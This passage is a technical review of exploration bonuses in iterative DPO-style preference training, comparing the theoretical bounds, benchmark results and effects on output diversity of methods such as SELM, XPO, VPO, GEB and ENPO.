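Taking the second response from a fixed reference model avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes a poor answer with a reward of 0, and two much better answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the poor answer in more than 99.9% of comparisons, so even thousands of these comparisons barely show which of the two is better. Comparing those two directly would favour the better one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove a lower bound for this case that is exponential in the reward range. This bound is weaker than their result for VPO, since it guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01 with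 probability 1/64. It is consistent with XPO's theorem, which already contains e^(2R_max).

Their remedy uses the moving calibration policy described earlier and changes the comparisons so that each pair contains one response from the latest policy and one from the policy before it. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* pairs responses in the same way. The regret of Li and Yan's method, meaning its total shortfall over all rounds, grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, and polynomially in the other parameters. But their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound depends on the number of responses, which is enormous for free text.

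This is probably the closest theoretical support for SELM's decision to push away from the previous iterate instead of the initial model, but it doesn't transfer directly because the two methods collect different comparisons. Li and Yan describe SELM, like XPO, as comparing the current policy with a fixed reference model. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, the dataset's own responses do provide a fixed source of comparisons. However, because of the resets and the discarding of earlier data, an analysis that uses one reference and all past comparisons doesn't cover SELM.

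### Removing the exponential in the reward range

Xie and colleagues described the exponential dependence on the reward range, R_max, as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that choosing comparisons differently removes it. They list the regret bounds of SELM, XPO and VPO among those that grow exponentially with R_max.

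The exponential comes from converting win rates into rewards. A small error in an estimated win rate becomes an error about 1/σ′(Δ) times as large in the reward difference, where Δ is the true difference and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This multiplier is 4 for equally good responses, about 22 for a difference of 3 and about 3,000 for a difference of 8. Comparisons against a much weaker model therefore give little information about how to improve a strong one.

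The SE-POPO algorithm gives a bonus for a high estimated win rate against a comparison policy, instead of a high estimated reward. The comparison policy starts as the initial model, and the algorithm replaces it at intervals with the best policy found so far. While the comparison policy is still weak, reward rises by at least a constant amount in each interval, so about R_max intervals are enough to make the comparisons close.

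Reaching an error of at most ε then takes on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences. For a reward range of 3, R_max⁷ is 2,187, while the corresponding exponential in XPO's theorem is about 163,000. Both figures omit constants and other factors. The result also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and the optimal policy to have a bounded KL divergence from the reference model.

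To avoid sampling new responses during training, Chen and colleagues dropped part of the bonus. The simplified version increases

E_{y'~π_sam}[σ(−β·log(π(y')/π_ref(y')))],

where π_sam is the comparison policy. Like the bonuses of SELM and XPO, it lowers the probability of another policy's responses. But the logistic function levels off at 1, so the gain from making a response ever rarer is limited.

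They also compared two sources for the second response in iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the win rate over the initial model was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. The gap is small but consistent with their argument about weak opponents. The average rewards for the third round are harder to use because the published table appears to have swapped the two values. If this pattern holds more widely, drawing one response from the initial model, as XPO's theorem requires, works slightly worse in practice than drawing both from the current policy.

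### A remedy with the opposite sign

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study preferences that no single reward can represent, such as cyclic ones. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat once both sides' KL penalties are counted. The usual iterative method, INPO, samples from the current policy and updates it towards responses that beat that policy.

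They prove an exponential lower bound for INPO too. With n samples per round, and with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy can remain exploitable by a constant amount as long as 4n(T+1) ≤ δ·e^(1/(4β)). For one sample per round and δ = 0.5, the policy can remain exploitable for about 520 rounds at β = 0.03 and 9 billion at β = 0.01. The policy's movement from round to round therefore doesn't guarantee enough exploration.

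Their remedy, ENPO, adds this term to the loss:

−α_t·Σ log π(y), summed over responses y from the previous iterate.

Minimising this term raises the probability of those responses. In expectation, and up to a constant, it penalises KL(π_{t-1}‖π), the divergence that SELM rewards. It keeps the new policy close to the old one, which stabilises the update and makes errors easier to control.

A separate explorer policy collects the informative comparisons. For two responses y and y′, define the disagreement between the new policy π_t and an alternative policy π as

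D(y, y′) = log(π_t(y)/π(y)) − log(π_t(y′)/π(y′)).

ENPO searches for two policies, an explorer and an alternative to π_t, that together maximise a ratio. The numerator is the square of the average disagreement between the alternative and π_t on pairs of responses, one from the previous iterate and one from the explorer. The denominator is a constant plus their squared disagreement on pairs already collected. The ratio is large if the alternative fits the past comparisons about as well as π_t but differs from it on responses that the explorer would write. In the next round, ENPO pairs each of the explorer's responses with one from an earlier policy.

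SELM's bonus has no such denominator, so it doesn't account for how much the judges have already revealed about a response. ENPO can explore while its main policy changes gradually. Its likelihood term also counteracts accidental drops in the probability of untested answers, while SELM's bonus amplifies those drops on average.

ENPO's regret grows as √T and polynomially in 1/β, but the analysed algorithm is far from practical for language models because round t requires on the order of t³ judgments (about a million in round 100) and an exact search over pairs of policies. The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search with a surrogate, so the analysis does not directly cover it. XPO has the same kind of gap.

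ENPO's opposite sign shows that exploration can avoid the exponential scaling without pushing the trained policy away from its predecessor. It doesn't show that SELM's sign is wrong, because ENPO solves a game in which the best response depends on the opponent, and Nan and colleagues use the likelihood term partly to keep the policy near a known path towards equilibrium.

### Is greedy sampling enough?

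Some theorists question whether optimism is needed. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm with no exploration bonus. It fits the preference data and adopts the policy that is optimal under that fit. Each comparison pairs a response from this policy with one from the initial model. The algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

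With a KL penalty of coefficient β and rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the initial model. The initial model therefore already writes, at some minimum rate, every response that the target policy writes often, so ordinary sampling will eventually find those responses.

The disagreement is over how long greedy sampling takes to become efficient. The regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.03. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their theorem is compatible with Proposition 2.1 because greedy sampling becomes efficient as rounds accumulate for any fixed β, but at small β it can need more rounds than is practical. In their simulations, which used six responses and β = 1, regret was only slightly higher without optimism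 than with it. This result provides little evidence about the small values of β for which Xie and colleagues designed XPO.

The guarantees below differ in their feedback, error measures and assumptions, so the table compares only how they scale and does not rank the methods by speed. The symbol d stands for each paper's own measure of complexity.

| Method | Main growth of the bound | Important restriction |
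|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | regret: e^(1/β)·d·log T | rewards between 0 and 1 |
| XPO | error: e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov/T) | exact minimisation; suitable second source |
| Li and Yan | regret: T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | one prompt, finite list of responses |
| SE-POPO | samples: d·R_max⁷/ε² | linear preferences; β close to zero |
| ENPO | regret: √T, polynomial in 1/β | about t³ judgments in round t |
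| BENPO | regret: (d/β)·log T | exact solution of a game in each round |

BENPO, a second algorithm by Nan and colleagues, fits an explicit preference model and searches for the response with the largest uncertainty bonus. Like greedy sampling, it achieves logarithmic regret, but it avoids the factor exponential in 1/β at the expense of more computation.

These results support optimism based on an estimate of what the data leave uncertain, but not necessarily every term called optimistic. The criticism by Li and colleagues doesn't apply to the loss SELM actually minimises, but the objections about uninformative comparisons apply even to a correctly derived bonus.

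According to *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, and explicit optimism has the better one when it is weak. Optimistic bounds usually contain the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all past data can still be badly wrong about a new case. This dimension can be very large for flexible models. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for greedy sampling without it, of order (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(N·T/δ), where β is the KL coefficient and N is the number of candidate reward functions.

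If the optimistic bound is proportional to (1/β) times the eluder dimension, the two bounds cross roughly where e^(2/β) equals that dimension. With rewards between 0 and 1, they cross at β ≈ 0.14 for a dimension of one million and at about 0.10 for a dimension of one billion. The second value is close to the one in XPO's experiments. The true dimension for a language model is unknown, and multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the crossover β by the same constant, so these bounds do not show whether a particular training run needs optimism.

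## Do models trained with the bonus perform better?

In the 2024 experiments, models trained with the bonus usually scored slightly higher than those trained with plain iterative DPO. The difference was about two points or less on the main chat benchmark, and repeated runs of a single method can differ by more than that. In a 2025 retest, Li and colleagues found no consistent improvement from SELM, XPO or VPO, but found a small one from their own GEB bonuses.

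### The 2024 results

AlpacaEval 2.0 contains 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested SELM on Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first tuned iterative DPO with a grid search over the number of rounds, the batch size, the learning rate and the rule for building new pairs, then trained SELM with the best settings, adding only the bonus. Zephyr also had one round of ordinary DPO before the three rounds shown below. Cen and colleagues repeated the Zephyr set-up with VPO and compared their scores with the published DPO scores instead of running DPO themselves. Xie and colleagues started XPO from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and ran their own baseline, identical except that α was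 zero.

| Starting model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Zephyr, VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, DPO | 23.27 | 23.68 | 27.33 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, XPO | 22.14 | 24.65 | 29.35 |

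After three rounds, SELM leads DPO by 2.1 points on Zephyr and 1.5 on Llama-3, XPO leads DPO by 2.0, and VPO scores the same as DPO. Three rounds of DPO alone raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 10.3 points, so the bonus adds little to what ordinary preference training achieves. DPO's score on that model was highest after round two, when it was only 0.8 points below SELM's round-three score.

Other benchmarks show smaller differences. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, SELM reached 7.61 against DPO's 7.46 on Zephyr and 8.25 against 8.18 on Llama-3. SELM's average over six academic benchmarks was 0.5 points higher on Zephyr and 0.2 higher on Llama-3. XPO scored 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with a model as judge. It also scored higher on all five academic benchmarks in the main results of Xie and colleagues, most clearly on the mathematics test GSM8K (75.97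 against 72.93). DPO scored higher on all four further benchmarks in their appendix.

Xie and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed can move win rates on the chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. Every lead in the third round is smaller than that. Zhang and colleagues average their scores over three runs but give no measure of spread, and the runs may be three evaluations of one trained model rather than of three separately trained models. All the results except VPO's favor the bonus. Together they are some evidence for a benefit, but none is convincing alone.

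Xie and colleagues also tested whether XPO needs less data. They compared their model with Llama-3-8B-Flow-Final, whose developers generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. XPO used two per prompt. It scored lower on AlpacaEval (29.35 against 31.7) but higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1), which is a good result with a quarter of the responses. However, the DPO baseline also used two per prompt and beat Flow-Final on Arena-Hard with a score of 24.9, so the bonus can't be the only reason XPO did well with fewer responses.

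### Does the lead appear when exploration would produce it?

Any benefit from exploration should appear only after round two. The bonus changes the model in round one, and the changed model then writes different responses, but training doesn't use the rankings of those responses until round two. A lead after round one must have another cause, such as a larger step away from the starting model.

XPO fits this pattern best. It trailed DPO by 1.1 points on AlpacaEval after round one and led by 1.0 after round two. Its bonus weight was zero in round three, so any effect of the bonus on the final lead came from the first two rounds. SELM also had no real lead after round one, but it was still slightly behind on both models after round two, when some benefit should have been visible.

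VPO shows the reverse, since its only lead, 2.0 points, appeared after round one and then disappeared. Its round-two win rates (21.84 length-controlled and 18.78 ordinary) also need checking, because they are identical to the ones Zhang and colleagues published for SELM, which may be a copying error.

A second VPO experiment is better evidence for a delayed benefit. Cen and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged its responses throughout training. With the bonus, the win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than with online DPO, but later overtook DPO's. Both the fluctuations and the final advantage over DPO in direct comparisons were larger at α = 0.1 than at 0.01. They suggest that the more varied data slow learning at first but help later.

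The same sequence appeared in a simulation with ten possible answers, averaged over 50 runs. A suitable bonus slightly increased the total shortfall during the first 100 iterations but reduced it in the long run. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but it provides little evidence of how often language models need the bonus, because a policy with only ten answers can try each one many times.

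### A retest with a common training procedure

Li and colleagues compared the SELM, XPO and VPO bonuses with plain DPO and three versions of GEB, using the same three-round procedure for all of them. They trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked two sampled responses per prompt. This tests the bonus terms more than the complete methods, since Zhang and colleagues' version of SELM also compares new responses with those already in the dataset.

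The main measure is the win rate against the starting model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with 64 samples per prompt. Li and colleagues don't name a separate judge for this test, so the reward model that ranked the training data apparently scored the test too. They later repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times, and the table gives the means and standard deviations from those runs.

| Method | Mistral, main run | Mistral, five runs | Llama-3, main run | Llama-3, five runs |
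|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 77.49 ± 1.32 | 73.11 | 72.89 ± 0.86 |
| SELM | 77.56 | | 74.19 | |
| XPO | 79.71 | | 72.40 | |
| VPO | 78.57 | | 71.61 | |
| GEB, linear | 81.00 | 80.60 ± 0.96 | 74.34 | 73.90 ± 1.10 |
| GEB, reciprocal | 80.00 | 79.69 ± 1.10 | 74.76 | 74.36 ± 0.92 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 | 79.60 ± 1.01 | 74.98 | 74.55 ± 1.02 |

None of the earlier bonuses beat DPO's win rate on both models. SELM's win rate was higher than DPO's on Llama-3 and lower on Mistral, while XPO and VPO showed the opposite pattern. All six win rates lie within two standard deviations of DPO's five-run mean, so the differences could plausibly be variation between runs. SELM and XPO have higher average rewards than DPO on both models, but by less than 0.01, and DPO's average reward varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs.

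The evidence for GEB is stronger. In the repeated runs, all three versions beat DPO on both models, by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama-3. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison with two other divergences as the penalty, which makes 18 comparisons. GEB had the higher mean in all 18, and the difference had a p-value below 0.05 in 13 of them. The comparisons aren't independent, because each set of three versions shares a DPO baseline, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

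It is less clear which feature of GEB is responsible. By a rough calculation not taken from the paper, a 200-token response whose tokens typically have probability 0.6 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. If the bonuses were applied to whole responses, the linear bonus would have almost no gradient and the reciprocal bonus would be enormous. The arctanh bonus would be almost exactly SELM's bonus at half the weight, because arctanh(1 − π) is close to ½·log(2/π) when π is small. None of the weights that Li and colleagues tried could bring the linear or reciprocal bonus into a usable range, so their code presumably uses a length-adjusted probability, which the theory behind the bonus does not cover.

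Part of the gain also comes from applying the bonus only to rejected responses. On Mistral, the linear version scored 81.00 with this restriction and 79.78 without it, so nearly half of its lead over DPO in the main run depends on the restriction. The restriction made almost no difference for the arctanh version.

Results outside the training domain are mixed. On AlpacaEval, the Llama-3 model scored 25.72 with DPO, 28.27 with the linear version and 24.90 with the arctanh version. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the arctanh version was the best of the four at 71.0, against 67.6 for DPO, a difference of 17 problems. GEB's clearest successes are in settings designed to require exploration. In a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, where the starting policy rarely gave the best one, all three GEB versions found the best answer, while DPO settled on a worse one. GEB's lead on standard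 mathematics benchmarks was also larger when Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. However, that test counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

The choice of penalty affected the win rate much more than the bonus did. When Li and colleagues replaced KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π) in the objective, DPO's win rate on Mistral fell from 78.42 to 51.11. In the main runs, no GEB bonus changed the win rate by more than about 3 points under any of the three penalties.

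### Choosing the bonus weight

Zhang and colleagues chose SELM's α using the average reward of the model's responses on held-out prompts. They also compared AlpacaEval scores for several values of α on Zephyr. At 0.0001 the model behaved much like DPO, and large values were less effective, so they used 0.001.

For Llama-3, however, Zhang and colleagues used 0.0001, the value that had made little difference on Zephyr. Either Llama-3 is more sensitive to the bonus, or much of its 1.5-point lead comes from something else. We can't tell which from the published scores. For other models, they recommend 0.001 or 0.005 and describe the results as barely sensitive to the choice.

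Selecting α this way may be a problem because answers that earn higher rewards from the training judge may not score higher with another judge. After round two on Zephyr, larger values of α shifted responses towards higher rewards from PairRM, which also ranked the training data, yet SELM's AlpacaEval score was 0.3 below DPO's.

Li and colleagues tried five weights, from 1 down to 10⁻⁸, and kept the best. Their usable range is very wide, with the bonus between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. This makes tuning easy but is slightly puzzling, because if a bonus at a millionth of the loss has a visible effect, one would expect a bonus 10,000 times larger to have a much bigger one. Part of the explanation may be that the size of a loss term is only a loose guide to the size of its gradient.

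Trying several weights also gives the bonus an advantage over a baseline that gets one attempt. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With DPO's run-to-run variation on Mistral, this is about 1.5 points, which could account for a good part of GEB's lead in the main run. The five repeated runs remove most of this bias if Li and colleagues fixed the weights beforehand. The bias is probably smaller for SELM, whose α was selected on a different measure from the benchmarks.

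### Gains from terms with the opposite sign

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DENPO, the practical version of ENPO. They report consistent improvements on several benchmarks over the other preference-training methods they tested, with the same amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues started from the same model for SELM, but little else is comparable, because ENPO's likelihood term has the opposite sign and a separate policy does the exploring. DENPO's results are therefore evidence that deliberate exploration helps, but not that SELM's way of exploring does.

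The offline version of VPO also raises a likelihood instead of lowering it. Cen and colleagues tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after about 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. This result is not surprising, because offline VPO trains directly on the correct answers. But it means that an improvement over DPO from adding a likelihood term is weak evidence about whether the term should raise or lower the likelihood.

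### The missing comparison with a smaller β

None of the benchmark comparisons tested the bonus against DPO with a better-chosen KL coefficient (β). Zhang and colleagues did not include β in their grid search, and Cen and colleagues reused the resulting settings for their own Zephyr runs. Xie and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for both XPO and DPO. Li and colleagues searched over the bonus weight but report no search over β.

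Probably the most serious gap in the evidence is that plain DPO with a different β might match even GEB's repeated gains. For small changes under an explicit penalty, the bonus acts like a reduction in β, and this may partly hold for DPO too. A fair test would try as many values of β as of the bonus weight and compare models that have moved about equally far from the initial model.

The benchmark comparisons of SELM, XPO, VPO and GEB were also small and short. They all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three rounds of training, and other models as judges of chat quality. Three rounds may be too few for exploration to improve the results. The XPO experiments used β = 0.1, and at that value the lower bound for online DPO doesn't predict a long delay, so a small difference in those experiments is compatible with the theory. A stronger test would use a smaller β and prompts whose best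 answers the initial model rarely writes.

It would also need more runs. If scores vary between runs by about 1.1 points, roughly the average for DPO in the retest, each method needs about five runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, and about 19 for a difference of one point.

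## Does repeated preference training reduce diversity, and does the bonus prevent it?

In most published experiments, a model's responses to a prompt become less varied over rounds of iterative DPO. Whether an exploration bonus slows that loss is largely untested. The most direct evidence is from Li and colleagues, who tested only their own GEB bonuses. The bonuses barely changed the variety of wording, but the models trained with them solved more hard mathematics problems within 16 attempts. These results are compatible because "diversity" refers to several properties that can change independently.

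### What the measures capture

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. It is 1 if no sequence repeats. Larger sets of text score lower because common phrases recur, so only sets of similar size are comparable.

Semantic spread measures how much responses differ in meaning. A small network such as Sentence-BERT turns each response into a vector, and the spread is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Two paraphrases have a spread near zero even if they share few words.

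Post-training can make a model's responses more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On creative-writing prompts, variety of wording, measured by a length-corrected variant of distinct-n, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while semantic spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

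Entropy, −E_{y~π}[log π(y|x)], measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In the prime-number example, it is 0.90 for the initial model, compared with 1.10 if all three answers were equally likely. Entropy captures skew that a count of unique responses misses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a DPO-trained model that produced 31 unique words with a highly skewed distribution. But entropy treats two rewordings of one idea as completely different responses.

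For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% on single attempts, but the first model's pass@16 is almost 100%, while the second's is 50%. Pass@k therefore reflects useful variety, though it also rises when a model becomes more accurate.

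A model's responses can vary within a prompt, when it answers the same prompt repeatedly, or across prompts. A model with one fixed answer to each question has no variety within a prompt but can have plenty across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback left models less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. The exploration bonus compares two policies on the same prompt, so variety within a prompt is more relevant to it.

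A model that explores during training can still end up with little diversity. To succeed, it only has to sample a good answer often enough for the judge to rank it, and can then concentrate on that answer. GEB succeeded this way in Li and colleagues' 1,000-answer simulation, where its final policy concentrated on a single answer, as DPO's did.

### Diversity over the rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained Mistral-7B in repeated rounds of DPO on pairs of the model's own correct and incorrect solutions. After each round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem and measured distinct n-grams, semantic spread and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect solutions, while accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 61.8% to a best of 71.0%.

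*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) ran six rounds on the same base model, resetting the reference to the previous iterate each time. In the plain version of its method, diversity declined steadily on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set. Drawing more solutions per problem gave training more to choose from but made the decline worse. In the best round on GSM8K, diversity among correct solutions was lower with 50 samples per problem than with 10, with distinct-n at 0.309 instead of 0.345 and semantic spread at 0.106 instead of 0.111.

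The narrower models' single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10 to 12 points, while their coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 50 attempts, stayed at about 97.5%. Wu, Li and Liu gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and later models had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach.

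These two studies agree, but they share an author, a base model and a focus on problems with checkable answers. DIVE's loss also gives half its weight to supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, which may narrow a model more than DPO does. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses repeated fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions in continuous time. The log-odds of correct solution a over correct solution b grow at the rate

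(p_a − p_b)/ρ,

where p_a and p_b are their probabilities and ρ is the total probability of correct solutions. Whichever solution starts ahead pulls further ahead until it has nearly all the probability. For "seven" at 0.6 and "two" at 0.1, the rate starts at 0.71.

According to the same analysis, DPO should even out the probabilities of the preferred solutions. This may not preserve different ideas, because a method that can be written out in many ways would gain a larger total share of the probability. Experiments by Wu, Li and Liu partly fit this prediction: semantic spread fell under iterative DPO but stayed slightly higher than under iterative fine-tuning.

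*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It applied up to six rounds of DPO to a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Descriptions of different activations did not converge on generic text, although each description became more repetitive. However, the ranking itself penalizes generic answers, because each activation has its own correct description. The variety here is also across prompts, so it could survive even if the model had only one answer left for each prompt.

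The effect of training on diversity also depends on the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic spread at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's spread.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
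| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

Think was trained on reasoning traces from only two teacher models and had already lost most of its spread before DPO began. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased its spread. These were single DPO stages on prepared pairs, not repeated rounds, but they suggest that a study could easily miss any harm from preference training if it starts from a model with little spread.

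Simulations also suggest that the strength of the penalty affects diversity. Chen, He and colleagues simulated iterative DPO on 4,924 preference tables with a consistent ordering, in the work on cyclic preferences described earlier. The final entropy depended mainly on an inverse temperature, which works like 1/β in this report's notation. Entropy stayed high when this parameter was small and fell as it grew. Sampling more from the current policy raised the final entropy slightly, so training on a model's own samples does not by itself explain the collapse.

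### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Preference training is meant to reduce diversity to some extent. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a Bradley-Terry judge picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. When K is very large, t rounds of this loop are equivalent to one round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t. Training for t rounds at β = 1 and resetting the reference each round gives the same result.

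With fewer candidates, each round changes the model less. In the prime-number example, one round lowers the probability of "nine" from 0.30 to 0.23 with K = 2 candidates, and to 0.18 in the limit of many candidates. A single round can multiply a response's probability by at most K.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance goes to zero. Variation in reward therefore disappears, which they describe as a loss of diversity. But the limiting distribution is the initial model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, so those outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another. For the prime-number prompt, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.41 over many rounds, entirely because "nine" is removed.

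Real models also lose variety among correct responses. Karouzos and colleagues compared the semantic spread of all 16 responses with the spread among the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow formatting instructions, 83% of the lost spread was also missing among correct responses, compared with 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The exact solution with an unbiased judge does not predict such losses, but a slightly biased judge could cause them, as could the shared weights and incomplete optimisation of real training.

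Loss of diversity hurts exploration when it spreads to prompts the model hasn't solved yet. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures diversity during reinforcement learning by counting different final answers. As the model's answers to solved questions became less varied, so did its answers to unsolved ones. Eventually it solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. Iterative DPO also draws its training pairs from the policy, so it may face the same problem, though the experiments did not use DPO.

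*REI* (2026) tracked 50 steps of reinforcement learning on research ideas and sorted every response into one of five categories, such as changes to the optimiser or the architecture. Over training, the responses shifted towards a single category. All seven training methods converged similarly at the token level, so token measures would not have shown which methods kept a wider range of ideas. In a multi-round replay, methods similar to GRPO earned early reward from one family of ideas and kept returning to it after using up its best ideas. A bonus for moving away from the previous iterate should help here if it changes the ideas and not only the wording.

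### What GEB changed

Li and colleagues measured distinct-n on the responses sampled in the last round of their main experiments. They measured pass@16 in a separate experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts.

| Measure | DPO | GEB, linear | GEB, reciprocal | GEB, arctanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.0189 | 0.0192 | 0.0191 | 0.0192 |
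| Distinct-2 | 0.2700 | 0.2694 | 0.2738 | 0.2730 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.6349 | 0.6323 | 0.6401 | 0.6391 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.8418 | 0.8420 | 0.8448 | 0.8447 |
| Pass@16, MATH-500 | 89.80 | 92.80 | 93.00 | 92.80 |
| Pass@16, OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59 | 65.78 | 64.59 |
| Pass@16, AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23 | 29.48 | 29.38 |
| Pass@16, average | 56.94 | 61.87 | 62.75 | 62.26 |

Li and colleagues describe the GEB samples as qualitatively more diverse. The changes in distinct-2 range from a fall of 0.2% to a rise of 1.4%, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. This is at most weak evidence for a very small increase in diversity.

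The measure is also poorly suited to the question. A distinct-1 score of 0.019 means that the number of different words is 1.9% of the total word count, which is possible only if the calculation pools responses to many prompts. Much of the variety then comes from differences between the prompts. If the pool contains two responses per prompt, as the training procedure suggests, the high distinct-4 score does rule out widespread copying, because identical pairs would make every four-word sequence occur at least twice and the score could not exceed 0.5. But the score doesn't rule out pairs that make the same point in different words, which is how Olmo 3 lost its diversity.

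A further result looks more favourable. Li and colleagues plotted the log-probability that the reference model assigns to the final round's samples, and GEB policies wrote more responses that the reference model finds unlikely. This shows movement into less familiar text, but not necessarily more variety, because

−E_{y~π}[log π_ref(y)] = H(π) + KL(π‖π_ref),

where H is entropy. The left side rises if the policy becomes more varied or if it moves further from the reference model. For the initial model in the prime-number example it is 0.90. For a policy that always writes "two" it is 2.30, with no variety at all. Longer responses also have lower log-probabilities unless the calculation averages over tokens.

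The unfamiliar responses were not just gibberish. GPT-4 rated responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under the usual KL penalty, the average was 1.24 for DPO and between 1.08 and 1.32 for the GEB versions.

The pass@16 gains are much larger, and every GEB version beat DPO on every test. The OlympiadBench gains, 6.8 to 8.0 points, are the most convincing of the three. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5 or 6 points there means fewer than two more problems solved.

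However, pass@16 can rise without responses becoming more varied. If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 7%, its chance of solving it within 16 attempts rises from 56% to 69%. The comparison doesn't include single-attempt accuracy, so the gain could come from better accuracy, greater variety, or both.

Exploration is a plausible cause of the rise in pass@16 because of how the training set was built. Every preference pair needed one correct and one wrong response, so a problem added no pairs until the model solved it at least once. A bonus that makes the first correct solution slightly more likely can therefore bring a new problem into the training data, and the preference loss then makes that solution common. This raises pass@16, though the final model may be no more varied than before. Distinct-n might also hardly change even if the model's methods did become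 more varied, because a new proof shares most of its vocabulary with a failed one.

Neither test compares the trained policies with the starting model, so the results do not show whether GEB slowed the loss of diversity over the rounds. Neither test includes SELM, XPO or VPO, so the results also provide little evidence about the original forms of the bonuses that push a model away from its previous iterate.

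### How pushing down a response can concentrate probability

When an update lowers the probability of a sampled response, most of the freed probability may go to the response that was already the most likely. Papers on DPO call this the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to such updates growing rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

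The single-sample pushes in the earlier prime-number example already have this effect. The table shows the probabilities after one such push, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than a real bonus step but makes the pattern visible. The calculation is not from the papers.

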